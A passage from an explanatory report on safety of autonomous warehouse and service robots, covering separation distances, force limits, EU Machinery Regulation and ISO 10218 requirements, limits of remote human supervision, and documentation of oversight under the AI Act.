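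Slow software has a similar effect. At full speed, every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 31 centimetres to the distance the robot must keep from people. If the robot relied on an AI person detector that took 0.3 seconds longer than the laser scanner, it would need about 3 metres. The detector could avoid unnecessary stops for pallets, but the robot would have to keep further away from people or drive more slowly.

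ISO 13855, a standard on positioning safeguards, sets walking speed at 1.6 metres per second. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* gives 2 metres per second for a reaching hand. Someone running at 3 metres per second could therefore hit the warehouse robot before it stopped, even if every part worked as designed.

Engineers can also use the formula in reverse to find the highest speed a layout allows. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* describes a hypothetical workstation where an arm moving at 1 metre per second needs 1.9 metres of separation but has only 1.5. Under the same assumptions, slowing the arm to about 0.7 metres per second would make the layout work. The designers could also improve the brakes, move the sensors or add a barrier. In the warehouse, a worker might step out from behind a rack 1.5 metres ahead, so the robot should pass such corners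 at just under 1 metre per second.

### Why a remote supervisor is too slow

Now suppose that the robot has no automatic protection, so a remote supervisor must stop it. Suppose also that the supervisor takes two seconds to notice a worker, decide and press the button, which is optimistic for somebody watching twelve robots. The robot travels 3 metres in those two seconds and another 38 centimetres while braking, about 3.4 metres in total. The worker can walk 4 metres towards it before it stops. With the allowances, the supervisor would have to start reacting when the robot and the worker were 7.7 metres apart.

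However slowly the robot drives, the supervisor could not guarantee safety within the 2.1 metres that the automatic system needs, because the worker alone covers 3.2 metres in two seconds. A person therefore cannot be the fallback against collision in a shared aisle. The supervisor can still help with slower problems, such as a robot that keeps returning to a crowded packing area.

The reliability levels in ISO 10218:2025 fit this division of work. IBF Solutions lists performance level d as the default for an automatic protective stop and the less demanding level c for a manual emergency stop. Designers may choose other levels if they carry out a more comprehensive risk assessment.

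### Limiting the force of contact

A robot that hands parts to a worker cannot stay two metres away. For these robots, engineers use power and force limiting, which allows contact but keeps its force and pressure below the limits that the 2025 standard lists for 29 body regions. The standard distinguishes transient contact, in which the person can recoil, from quasi-static contact, in which the robot clamps a body part and the person cannot move away.

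For transient contact, *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* treats the collision as the compression of a spring. The energy of the moving robot goes into compressing the body, which gives a maximum speed of:

v_max = F_max / √(k × μ)

F_max is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the body region, and μ = 1 / (1/m_person + 1/m_robot) combines the effective masses of the person and the robot. The effective mass is the share of the total mass that takes part in the collision.

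Illustrative values for a blow to the chest are an effective mass of 40 kilograms, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a force limit of 280 newtons. If the robot's arm has an effective mass of 10 kilograms, it may move at up to 0.63 metres per second. If the whole robot drives into the worker with an effective mass of 200 kilograms, the speed limit drops to 0.31 metres per second, about a fifth of the warehouse robot's top speed. Padding that halved the stiffness would raise the arm's speed limit to about 0.89 metres per second.

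The formula gives only a preliminary limit, so engineers must measure contact on the real machine. The formula also does not cover clamping. If the gripper pins a hand against a rack, the motors can keep pushing after the initial impact.

Pressure depends on what the robot is holding. A force of 100 newtons produces a pressure of 10 newtons per square centimetre when spread over a 10-square-centimetre pad, but 200 when applied through the corner of a box with a contact area of half a square centimetre. A robot that is safe with an empty, padded gripper may therefore be unsafe once its learned controller makes it pick up a screwdriver. To rely on force limits, the manufacturer has to restrict which objects the robot may handle, or slow it down for the most hazardous ones.

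Hartmann and colleagues conclude that keeping a distance from people will often suit faster applications better than limiting force. The warehouse robot could do both, keeping its distance while it drives and limiting its force while it stands at a packing table and hands over boxes.

### Contact and psychological stress

Section 1.3.7 of Annex III to the EU Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to design moving parts to prevent contact that could lead to accidents. Where risks persist, manufacturers must fit guards or protective devices. The rule does not prohibit all contact, so a robot arm that brushes a sleeve too gently to hurt anyone can comply.

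The section also requires manufacturers to adapt how they prevent dangerous contact, and psychological stress from interacting with the machine, to two situations. The first is coexistence, in which people and machines share a space without working together directly, as when a worker walks past the warehouse robot. The second is interaction, as when a worker takes a box from the robot's gripper.

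The Regulation sets no measure or limit for stress. Neither method in ISO 10218 covers stress either, because a robot can keep the right distance or stay below every force limit and still frighten people. A quiet robot that repeatedly approaches a packer from behind and brakes two metres away would satisfy the distance formula, but the packer might still spend the shift nervously checking behind them.

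A manufacturer could reduce this stress by making the robot approach from the front, slow down earlier than the formula requires and keep its arm folded while driving. The manufacturer could also ask workers in a trial warehouse which movements alarm them. These measures limit the controller's freedom to choose the fastest path, and no formula determines how strict the limits should be.

### The dispute over physical guards

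In Section 1.3.8, the European Union explains how to choose protection against moving parts. For parts that transmit power, such as belts and gears, it lists only fixed guards and movable guards with an interlock, which stops the machine when somebody opens the guard. For parts that do the work, such as a gripper, it also allows protective devices such as laser scanners.

In April 2026, France told the Commission's Machinery Expert Group that a draft revision of ISO 12100 conflicted with the Regulation. ISO 12100 is the general standard on assessing and reducing machinery risks, and ISO 10218 relies on it. According to the group's draft minutes, the revision would allow other solutions where fixed and interlocking guards are impractical, while the Regulation requires physical barriers. Some participants argued that physical guards should not be the only way to comply, while others stressed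 the Regulation's aim of preventing mechanical hazards. The group broadly agreed that the draft needed improvement and alignment.

France's objection is strong for belts and gears, since the Regulation offers no alternative to guards for them. A manufacturer can usually cover a robot's gears without limiting what the robot does. The objection is weaker for working parts because the Regulation expressly allows protective devices for them.

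When operators need to reach a working part during operation, however, the Regulation requires fixed or interlocking guards around the sections that the work does not use, and adjustable guards around the rest. It does not mention scanners here, so on a strict reading the warehouse robot would need a physical guard around the arm from which workers take boxes.

A force-limited arm might avoid this result, because section 1.3.7 requires guards or protective devices only where a risk of dangerous contact persists. But the manufacturer would have to present the force limits as part of the arm's safe design, and could not easily call them a protective device, because section 1.4.3 requires such devices to prevent people from reaching parts while they are moving.

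The revised standard cannot change the Regulation. If the standard's final text allows more than section 1.3.8 does, the Commission can restrict its citation, and a manufacturer that relied on the standard alone would then have no presumption of conformity on that point.

### Lost speed and unnecessary stops

The best recent field evidence on how separation limits a robot's autonomy comes from Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*. They installed cameras in two working robot cells at two companies. In each cell, a laser scanner slowed the arm when someone entered an outer warning field and stopped it when someone entered an inner protective field. The cameras recorded where people went over several shifts, and software distinguished people working at the cell from passers-by.

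Workers spent most of their time in a small area in front of the cell. Passers-by who had no need to be there also entered the field and caused stops. The researchers replayed the recorded movements against several possible fields and compared the time lost to stops with the time lost to lower speeds. In one cell, their method reduced the protective distance from 1.74 to 1.44 metres (about 17%) while still meeting the separation requirement. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells.

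This gain is useful, but two cells are too few to show what other factories could expect. Bajrami and colleagues call the results indicative, and confidentiality agreements prevented them from publishing all the data. The cameras had no control over the arm, so a detection error could lead to a poor recommendation but could not disable the scanner. A safety engineer had to review each proposed field.

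A smaller field saves time only if it prevents enough unnecessary stops to make up for the robot's lower speed. For example, a 60-metre trip takes the warehouse robot 40 seconds at 1.5 metres per second and two minutes at 0.5. If each unnecessary stop adds six seconds, the smaller field must prevent at least 14 stops on that trip to save time. The larger field is clearly better in a quiet aisle, but the smaller one could be better beside a busy canteen door.

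Software can also reduce the loss of autonomy by predicting people's movements. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) compared three controllers for a robot arm, using the same recorded human movements for each, in simulations lasting 15,000 seconds (just over four hours). The conventional controller assumed that the person would keep approaching at a constant speed. The other two used the person's acceleration to predict how close the person and the arm would get while the arm was stopping, and could also move the arm away from its planned path.

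| Controller | Laps completed | Planned positions reached | Average share of planned speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional distance monitoring | 41 | 100% | 15% |
| Prediction, with limits on leaving the path | 789 | 93% | 81% |
| Prediction, without those limits | 994 | 63% | Not applicable |

The conventional controller needed about six minutes per lap, compared with 19 seconds for the predictive controller that stayed near its path. But counting laps can overstate output, because an arm that misses 7% of its positions might fail to pick up some boxes. The fastest controller also swung into the operator's workspace.

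The predictive method was not perfectly safe either. In a test with live tracking, the real arm was sometimes moving towards the person when the gap was below the minimum, because the person had moved in a way the software did not predict and the arm could not reverse immediately. Parma and colleagues describe safety as mathematically guaranteed, but the guarantee depends on the prediction. They suggest a larger allowance for error, which would reduce the time saved.

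Factory robots that use machine learning also stop for people. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, the robot slowed to 70% of its normal speed when somebody entered a zone reaching 0.3 to 0.6 metres beyond its table, and stopped when somebody entered its workspace. This happened repeatedly as workers loaded and unloaded materials. A zone this narrow leaves the robot little time to stop before a walking person reaches it, so such a design also needs limits on contact force. The researchers describe the monitoring system as a prototype, not a certified safety system.

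Stopping the whole fleet disrupts much more work than stopping one robot. *Safe Human Robot Navigation in Warehouse Scenario* (2025) warns that halting every robot because of a problem such as a dropped package hinders productivity. If all twelve warehouse robots stop for five minutes and each normally makes 60 picks an hour, the warehouse loses 60 picks. Stopping only the robots in the affected aisle would lose fewer picks, but the software must be able to identify them.

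Fraunhofer IPA's *Robot Safety in Industry 4.0* (2025), a survey of 203 European industry experts, attributes about 20% of the engineering cost of robot applications to safety compliance. Among participants with experience of risk assessment, 53% considered current safety technology inadequate for robots without fences. Their reasons included poor economics, limited awareness of the surroundings and difficulty in handling parts and tools. These are opinions, and the institute develops tools for the problems it asked about, but the responses match the trade-offs in the experiments.

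Bajrami and colleagues found that companies do not always welcome methods that reduce unnecessary stops, despite what the survey might suggest. They could recruit only two companies, partly because of concerns about data protection. Even those two were reluctant to change a safety design that had already passed its acceptance test, because a change meant a new risk assessment. A field that is too large can therefore remain in place for years, and it is easier to size it correctly before the robot starts work.

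### Safeguards that people bypass or misread

Unnecessary stops give people a reason to defeat the safeguards. A technician under pressure might reduce the warehouse robot's protective field from 2.1 metres to 1 metre and leave its speed unchanged. If someone then walked towards the robot, it would still be moving at about 1.1 metres per second when it reached them. Until then, the change would look like an improvement because the robot would stop less often.

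The Machinery Regulation requires guards and protective devices that are not easy to bypass. ISO 10218:2025 adds protection for safety settings, including checksums that reveal changes to a value. Hartmann and colleagues also note new guidance on preventing people from defeating safeguards at loading stations. These measures make tampering harder but do not remove the motive, so a manufacturer probably improves safety more by fixing the cause of the false stops than by only locking the settings.

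People can misuse a stop function without disabling it. If workers press the emergency stop at the end of every shift, colleagues may no longer treat it as a sign of danger. The new standard therefore requires a separate normal stop, which IBF Solutions says should reduce this misuse.

Manual control can weaken protection too. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) describes tests in which one robot had a target speed of 0.3 metres per second in autonomous mode. Under remote control, it went faster and exceeded the acceptable impact force. The motor drives should therefore enforce the same speed limit in both modes.

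A robot that stops or hesitates may also mislead people nearby. It might be waiting for someone to pass, have a fault, or be about to restart. A worker who assumes that it has broken down may reach under the arm just as the scanner detects a clear aisle and the robot restarts. The factory robot above had a light that was red for a stop, yellow for reduced speed and green for normal operation. This helps, but a worker cannot tell from a red light whether the robot can restart by itself. A warning sound and a short delay before each restart would give the worker time to move away.

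Few recent studies appear to measure how often workers bypass robots' safeguards or misread their stops. Parma and colleagues warn that evasive movements could confuse an operator, but they did not test this. Lost throughput is better measured, so companies risk giving it more weight than these problems.

### How much autonomy four settings can bear

A robot can have more freedom where people's safety depends less on its decisions. The four settings below differ in who is present, how much space there is and whether anyone controls access.

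| Setting | People nearby | Main protection | Autonomy it can bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenced factory | Maintenance staff, with the robot stopped | Fence and interlocked gate | High, including fast and unpredictable movement |
| Shared warehouse | Trained workers | Distance, with force limits at handovers | Free choice of routes and tasks, within fixed speed limits |
| Hospital | Staff, patients and visitors | Low speed, distance and low force | Choice of routes for deliveries, but little freedom in physical contact |
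| Home | Residents, children and guests | Low weight, speed and force | High for light robots, low for heavy ones |

Behind a factory fence, a robot with a learned controller can make unusual movements without endangering anyone, as long as the fence also contains anything the robot might throw. If the robot's arm takes one second to stop, a person walking in at 1.6 metres per second gets 1.6 metres past the gate in that time. Where this would bring someone within reach of the arm, the Regulation requires the gate to stay locked until the danger has passed. The fence allows a great deal of autonomy, but it prevents the robot from working alongside people.

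The shared warehouse trades some of that freedom for flexibility. *Infrastructure-based Autonomous Mobile Robots for Internal Logistics* (2025) describes six robots at Volvo's truck operations that make up to 130 trips a day, driving 150 metres among pedestrians and manually operated vehicles. External cameras and central software guide them, while a short-range radar and a bumper on each robot trigger emergency braking. The robots carry one kind of part along a predefined road network, although the designers also wanted to keep them simple and cheap. This shows that robots with narrow tasks can do useful work in mixed traffic, but not that a robot free to choose any task would be equally safe there.

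The people in a hospital corridor are different from those in a warehouse aisle. According to ISO (2025), the part of ISO 10218 on robot applications does not cover places open to the public or non-working adults. Its contact limits are based on pain thresholds, but a push that causes no pain could still knock over a patient on crutches. A delivery robot can reasonably choose its own route and wait for a lift. It should slow down well before it meets a patient, and it needs somewhere to wait that does not block an emergency bed. A robot that lifts or turns a patient cannot avoid contact, so a trained member of staff should be beside it.

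Homes have even less room. In a kitchen 2.5 metres wide, a robot that needed 2.1 metres of separation could hardly move while anyone else was there. Nobody manages access or trains the guests, so the robot's own weight, speed and shape have to make it safe. A 4-kilogram vacuum cleaner moving at 0.3 metres per second carries about 0.2 joules of kinetic energy, compared with 225 joules for a 200-kilogram warehouse robot at full speed. Most of the vacuum's mistakes are harmless, except near stairs, so it can move freely elsewhere.

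Moving slowly does not make a 60-kilogram humanoid safe in the same way. If it is 1.7 metres tall, a fall releases about 500 joules however slowly it was walking. It could also harm people without touching them. *Physical AI* gives the example of a robot mixing incompatible cleaning agents, which neither a distance formula nor a force limit would prevent. A sensible start would be to limit such a robot to a short list of tasks and objects, and to keep the chemicals in a cupboard it cannot open.

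## How well people oversee autonomous robots

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, overseers must be able to monitor a robot, stay aware of automation bias and intervene when something goes wrong. Psychologists have studied these abilities since the 1940s, first in radar operators and more recently in people who supervise automated cars. Their results suggest that supervisors are poor at spotting rare failures hour after hour, but better at answering alerts from robots that have already stopped.

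### Noticing rare failures

People who watch for rare events tend to miss more of them as time passes, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the first major laboratory studies to Mackworth in 1948. *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* reports that the decline in one of Mackworth's two-hour tasks was most pronounced after 30 minutes. Later experiments found that the decline could begin within five minutes if the task was demanding.

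Researchers at Texas Tech and Rice University found a similar decline in automated driving. Volunteers spent 40 minutes in a simulated car that mostly drove itself, watching for hazards that the automation might miss. They did worse as the drive went on, and worse still when the researchers made monitoring more demanding. Their ability to react to these hazards fell by as much as 21% (Auto Dealer Today, *Study*, 2019). The lead author, Eric Greenlee, concluded that drivers clearly do not stay as alert as such cars require (Rice University, 2019). After an earlier experiment, he had called it "untenable" to expect reliable, attentive oversight from drivers (*Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?*, 2018).

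That verdict may be too harsh for trained staff, because little of the evidence comes from real workplaces. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* counts 608 indexed studies of the vigilance decrement, but only four in real-world settings. Of the two that concerned radar, one found a decline after 30 to 45 minutes and the other found none among 16 operators.

The remedy for the decline depends on its cause. Klein and Feltmate explain that tired observers may become worse at telling a hazard from a normal scene, or may want more evidence before they raise the alarm, or both. Breaks and clearer displays might help with the first problem. The second might improve more if managers never criticised a supervisor for a mistaken stop.

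In the warehouse, divided attention probably matters more than fatigue. Suppose a box is slipping off one robot for 20 seconds and no sensor detects it. A supervisor who looks at each of twelve robots for five seconds a minute has a 42% chance of looking at that robot's picture during that time. If they notice nine out of ten hazards they look at, they have about a 38% chance of catching this one. If fatigue reduced their detection rate by 21%, that chance would fall to 30%.

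### Taking over in time

The largest body of evidence on human takeovers comes from studies of cars that drive themselves until they reach a limit and then ask the driver to take control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it partly reflects how long people chose to wait.

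The meta-analysis also compared conditions within the same studies. The last column of the table below lists what each might correspond to in a control room.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time | Possible equivalent for a remote supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a device | 1.33 s slower | Using a phone when the alert arrives |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 s slower | Dozing on a night shift |
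| A request to take over, compared with none | 0.58 s faster | An alert instead of a silent failure |
| A sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal alone | 1.41 s faster | An audible alarm |
| A second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 s faster | A practice run earlier in the day |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound or vibration are less certain because each is based on five or fewer studies. Almost all the experiments used simulators. Martens and Zhang (2020) write in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that averages don't show how slow some individuals are, and that these people matter most because collisions are outliers. The meta-analysis measured how quickly people took over, not how well they drove afterwards.

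*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found that a significant minority of drivers need much longer than average to take back control. Researchers have therefore suggested giving drivers between 5 and 15 seconds. In the studies that Liang and colleagues used to estimate a safety margin, drivers took 2.65 seconds on average, and the suggested allowance added another 6 seconds. More time is not always better, because drivers may mistake a very early request to take over for a false alarm.

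These times are probably too short for a remote supervisor. A driver is in the car, sees the road and controls only one vehicle, while the supervisor must first work out which of twelve robots needs help and what is happening around it. Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025) reports an average response time of 13 seconds in a simulated control room. The warehouse robot would travel almost 20 metres in that time. But the participants were judging whether a vehicle needed help, so some of the 13 seconds was sensible waiting rather than slow reaction.

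The two seconds assumed earlier for a supervisor to notice a worker and press stop were therefore optimistic. But unlike a car on a motorway, a warehouse robot can usually stop where it is. To give its supervisor the 8.65 seconds that Liang and colleagues' figures imply, a robot at full speed would have to detect a problem 13 metres ahead. If it stops before it requests help, the supervisor has as long as the robot can hold its safe state. The car studies are therefore more useful for designing alerts than for setting a deadline for people to prevent a collision.

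### Network delay

A remote supervisor also sees everything slightly late. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the typical one-way delay between its robotaxis and its remote staff at 150 milliseconds for centres in the United States and 250 for those abroad. In 2026, US Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies for such figures. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports average delays ranging from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and a worst case of 500 at one company.

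If the picture takes 250 milliseconds to reach the operator and the command takes another 250 milliseconds to return, the warehouse robot travels 75 centimetres during the delay. That is a serious error for someone steering it around a pallet with a joystick, but the delay hardly matters to someone who takes 13 seconds to decide whether a stationary robot needs help.

Variation in the delay can cause more trouble than its average length. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites earlier findings that remote drivers cope better with small, steady delays than with highly variable ones, presumably because they can learn to allow for a constant lag. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) links sudden increases in delay to unstable steering, late braking and disorientation, and notes that researchers have struggled to define a safe threshold. Participants in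 the *Operating in the Unknown* (2025) simulator experiment drove well enough despite delays, but the researchers called for studies in real traffic.

This suggests that the speed limit under joystick control in the warehouse should fall as the delay grows or becomes erratic. Humanoids may need further precautions. A safety filter may also change the operator's commands, as in the electrical-switching tests described earlier. An operator who sees an unexpected movement may not know whether the filter, the network or their own mistake caused it.

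### Trusting the machine too much

In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech tested whether people would follow an unreliable robot in an emergency. The robot first guided each of 26 participants to a meeting room, making an obvious mistake on the way for about half of them. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. The robot pointed towards an unfamiliar exit instead of the door the participants had come in through. All 26 followed it, including those who had just seen it fail. In smaller follow-up tests, some people followed the robot even after an experimenter told them it was broken.

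The experiment shows how strongly a robot can influence people under stress, but the participants were not supervisors. Nobody had trained them or made them responsible for checking the robot, and some may have suspected that there was no fire. A warehouse worker who meets a robot during an evacuation is in a similar position, so a robot moving out of the way of the exit should avoid lights or gestures that people could mistake for directions.

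More recently, *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) analysed the Coventry experiment, in which 24 people had the job of watching simulated automated vehicles and deciding which ones needed help from another operator. Each vehicle displayed a message explaining why it had stopped. Participants sent help 92% of the time when the message included a request for it, and left the vehicle alone 94% of the time when it did not.

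Following an accurate message is reasonable, so these percentages do not prove overtrust. A second result is more worrying, because one signal seems to have reassured people both when the vehicle was fine and when the researchers had designed the situation to prompt intervention. The signal was a coloured border that normally turned amber after a vehicle had stood still for ten seconds, which meant that the stop was probably temporary. When the researchers left it out, participants intervened more often in both cases. The researchers had expected them to miss more problems without it.

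Bogg and Birrell consider the alert useful on balance because it reduced unnecessary interventions. They suggest that the display should confirm when the vehicle is performing as expected and omit this message when the software's confidence is low. This is sensible as long as confidence is low when the software is likely to be wrong. If the warehouse robot's person detector classifies a crouching worker as a box with high confidence, a reassuring message would discourage the supervisor from checking when a check is most needed.

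People can also intervene too often. In the Coventry experiment, the longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely participants were to act, whether or not it needed help. More than half of the unnecessary interventions happened while passengers were getting in or out. Participants could not see the passengers' progress, and some asked for cameras inside the vehicle. A robot waiting for a worker to unload it could cause the same doubt, which a status message such as "unloading, two of five boxes left" might resolve.

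### One supervisor and twelve robots

Engineers estimate how many robots one person can handle with a measure called fan-out:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot can work after an instruction before its performance drops noticeably. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to attend to the robot. *Human-Robot Interaction using VAHR* (2023) calls these neglect tolerance and interaction effort. If a robot works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, its fan-out, the number of such robots one person can handle, is ten.

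Measured values can be far lower. In a search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) found a fan-out of 1.66 for a robot that could not plan and 2.30 for one that could. Even the better robot took up about 43% of its operator's time. Modern robots can need much less help. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how long a person had to assist one robot with four tasks. It did not test anyone with ten robots, but estimated from these measurements that ten would occupy that person 8.5% to 30.8% of the time. The same calculation gives 10% to 37% for twelve robots.

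Suppose that each robot in the warehouse sends five alerts an hour and each alert takes 30 seconds to handle. Each robot needs attention once every 12 minutes, so the fan-out is 24. Twelve robots would keep the supervisor busy half the time. If each alert takes a full minute, the fan-out drops to 12, and the same twelve robots take up all of the supervisor's time.

Fan-out leaves out the time needed to watch robots that have not asked for help. The Coventry experiment measured this monitoring separately by having participants watch groups of three, five, seven and nine vehicles for 15 minutes each and hand any problem to somebody else. According to *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), by the same researchers, participants monitored best with five to seven vehicles and understood the situation best with five. With only three, they tended to micromanage.

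The evidence on nine vehicles is less clear. According to the paper's abstract, brief surges to nine were manageable without a significant loss of performance, but the university's press release describes a considerable drop. The experiment does not support asking one person to watch twelve robots closely, and it was too short to show what happens after several hours. However, the warehouse is simpler than suburban traffic, and its robots move more slowly.

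Robotaxi companies avoid the problem by not asking anyone to watch continuously. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. They answer questions from the vehicles' software and do not drive. If every vehicle were on the road, staff could spend an average of at most 1.4 minutes an hour on each. Outsiders cannot check how close Waymo comes to this limit, because Waymo and the six other companies that Senator Markey's office asked refused to say how often their staff intervene.

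The ratio is also a poor measure of the total human work behind a robot. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) describes "autonomous" delivery robots that field operators quietly followed along their routes, while shop staff loaded them and dealt with their alerts. *Attune* (2026) notes that interventions are often physical, such as clearing an obstacle. A warehouse that counts only its remote supervisor may therefore underestimate how many people its robots need, because it leaves out the workers who free stuck robots.

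### When alarms coincide

A supervisor's average workload is a poor guide to how long alerts wait, because delays can grow much faster than the time needed to handle each alert. If the warehouse's 60 alerts an hour arrive at random and each takes 30 seconds, the supervisor is busy half the time and a new alert waits about 15 seconds on average. If the alerts are harder and each takes 54 seconds, the supervisor is busy 90% of the time and the average wait rises to roughly four minutes.

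Alerts sometimes arrive together because one cause can affect every robot. If a power cut darkens the warehouse and all twelve robots send alerts at once, the last one waits five and a half minutes for help. The delay is only an inconvenience if they have all stopped in safe places, but it is dangerous if one is holding a load over somebody's workstation.

Slow answers from remote staff also added to congestion in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its robotaxis could treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes sent staff a request for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the power cut, and the requests created a backlog while the streets were already overloaded. Waymo paused its service and later began updating the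 software so that the cars could cross such junctions more decisively.

The confirmation rule had worked in smaller outages. Koopman, the safety engineer who analysed the Cruise accident, told Fortune (2025) that the disruption looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. That seems right, since each request was a sensible precaution and the trouble came from having so many at once. Letting the cars decide without confirmation shortens the queue, but it also removes a human check in situations where the company had thought one worthwhile.

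Interface design can help a supervisor handle requests from several robots at once. In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) gave 23 people up to four simultaneous requests from automated vehicles and compared three ways of guiding the vehicles. Participants clearly preferred planning a path for the vehicle, and they resolved the fewest requests when guiding its trajectory. For the warehouse robots, the Machinery Regulation limits the supervisory function to stopping the robots, starting them and moving them to safety, so the display should mainly help the supervisor choose which robot to deal with first.

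### Who gets the blame

If people often miss rare failures and respond late, requiring a person to be in charge may only give everyone someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, the nearest human operator takes the blame for an accident, even if they had little control over it, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

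Ben Green argues that policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He says these policies can legitimise flawed systems and let agencies "shirk accountability" for the harm. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) takes up this criticism. The paper uses "humanwashing" to mean language about a "human in the loop" that makes a system look safe without showing what the human achieves. It also cites a review of more than a hundred studies, which found that people working with AI performed worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone.

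Wilson and colleagues direct their criticism at systems that make decisions about people, such as in healthcare and finance. They accept that robots have real control loops, in which information flows from sensors to a person and commands flow back to the motors. Their complaint about the metaphor therefore doesn't apply to robots, but Elish's complaint about blame still does. A supervisor with a working stop button is part of a real loop, yet cannot prevent a collision that happens within a second.

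An incident in Austin, Texas, in January 2026 shows how hard it can be to assign responsibility. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026), a preliminary account by US accident investigators, reports that a Waymo robotaxi correctly stopped for a school bus. Its software then sent a remote agent a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the robotaxi drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

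The agent gave the wrong answer and was in a position to affect the outcome. But blaming the agent alone would leave several questions unanswered. In his report, Senator Markey asks whether the agent saw outdated information and why the vehicle followed unsafe advice, given that Waymo says its software can reject such advice. The investigators have not yet determined the cause.

The AI Act places its oversight duties on providers and deployers and does not make the overseer mainly responsible, although the deployers' duties will not cover most warehouse robots. After an accident, it is much easier to find a log showing that the supervisor ignored an alert than evidence that the firm gave that person too many robots. The documentation should therefore record the supervisor's workload at the time, including how many alerts were waiting.

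### Oversight as one layer among several

Critics are right that a supervisor who misses half of all hazards is a poor safeguard alone, but that supervisor can still be a valuable addition to good automatic protection. Suppose that a robot and a worker come into conflict 10,000 times a year and the automatic protection fails in ten of those cases. The supervisor would miss 5,000 cases working alone, but as a backup would reduce the failures from ten to five.

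This calculation assumes that the supervisor has enough time to act in those ten cases and can notice what the automatic system missed. A supervisor who relies on alerts from the same faulty detector would catch almost none of them. A separate ceiling camera, or reports from workers in the aisle, would make the supervisor's checks more independent of the detector.

Sharma and Pursiainen argue for combining people and AI in critical infrastructure because they have different weaknesses. AI may fail in situations its designers did not foresee, where people can interpret the context and improvise. But stress and too much information impair human judgement in a crisis. People are therefore most useful for unfamiliar problems that develop slowly enough for them to think.

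In the Austin incident, the vehicle had already provided protection by stopping, but a human's answer removed that protection. The incident shows why a robot's own safety functions must keep working when a supervisor orders it to proceed.

### What helps supervisors

Reducing the number of robots per person has the best support, although the evidence comes mainly from one experiment with 24 people. If the logistics firm gave two supervisors six robots each, both would be within the range that worked best in Coventry. Alerts would take a quarter of each supervisor's time, and after a power cut the last robot would wait two and a half minutes instead of five and a half, but the firm would have to pay a second salary. Giving supervisors three robots each would cost more and might lead to needless interventions.

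Earlier alerts help if they leave time to act and do not become routine. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) lists a requirement that warnings of a coming failure account for how long the user needs to adjust. A robot with a low battery could warn its supervisor ten minutes before it has to park, rather than when it is already blocking an aisle. Alerts cannot cover everything. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) studied remote supervisors with different levels of experience and concluded that robots should be able to request help and that people should be able to step in unprompted.

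Participants were one second faster at a second takeover, which suggests that drills work. They usually repeated the task soon afterwards, so the result does not show how long the benefit lasts. Sharma and Pursiainen call for substantial investment in simulation and exercises. For the warehouse, a monthly drill could combine the deliberate errors that AESIA suggests with several alarms at once. Practising only single, correctly reported faults could teach supervisors to trust the display.

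Much less evidence exists on clear authority to stop, even though the law and most design guidance treat it as essential. In the Coventry experiment, participants could call another operator without facing any consequences themselves. A real supervisor who can stop the fleet without asking a manager may still hesitate if it means having to explain an hour of late orders. The firm could make that decision easier by leaving picks lost during a stop out of supervisors' performance reviews.

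## Documenting and testing oversight and fallback

An inspector who visits the warehouse can press a robot's stop button and see whether it works. But the inspector needs documents and logs to learn which dangers the manufacturer expected a supervisor to catch, how many robots it thought one person could handle, and whether anybody tested this.

The Machinery Regulation's rules on such records apply to the warehouse robot from January 2027. The AI Act's more detailed rules will apply directly to makers of surgical robots, but to the warehouse robot only through the delegated acts.

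### What the AI Act requires on paper

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management system throughout the AI system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, estimate how serious they are, take measures against them, and repeat the process when data from use reveals new risks. The provider must also test the AI system before sale against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand. This rule is especially important for oversight, because a provider could otherwise choose thresholds that its results already meet.

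VDE's *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), an article from the German electrical engineering association, describes oversight as a risk control that the provider must implement and verify within this system. As with a brake, the provider would therefore need evidence that a supervisor will catch a danger.

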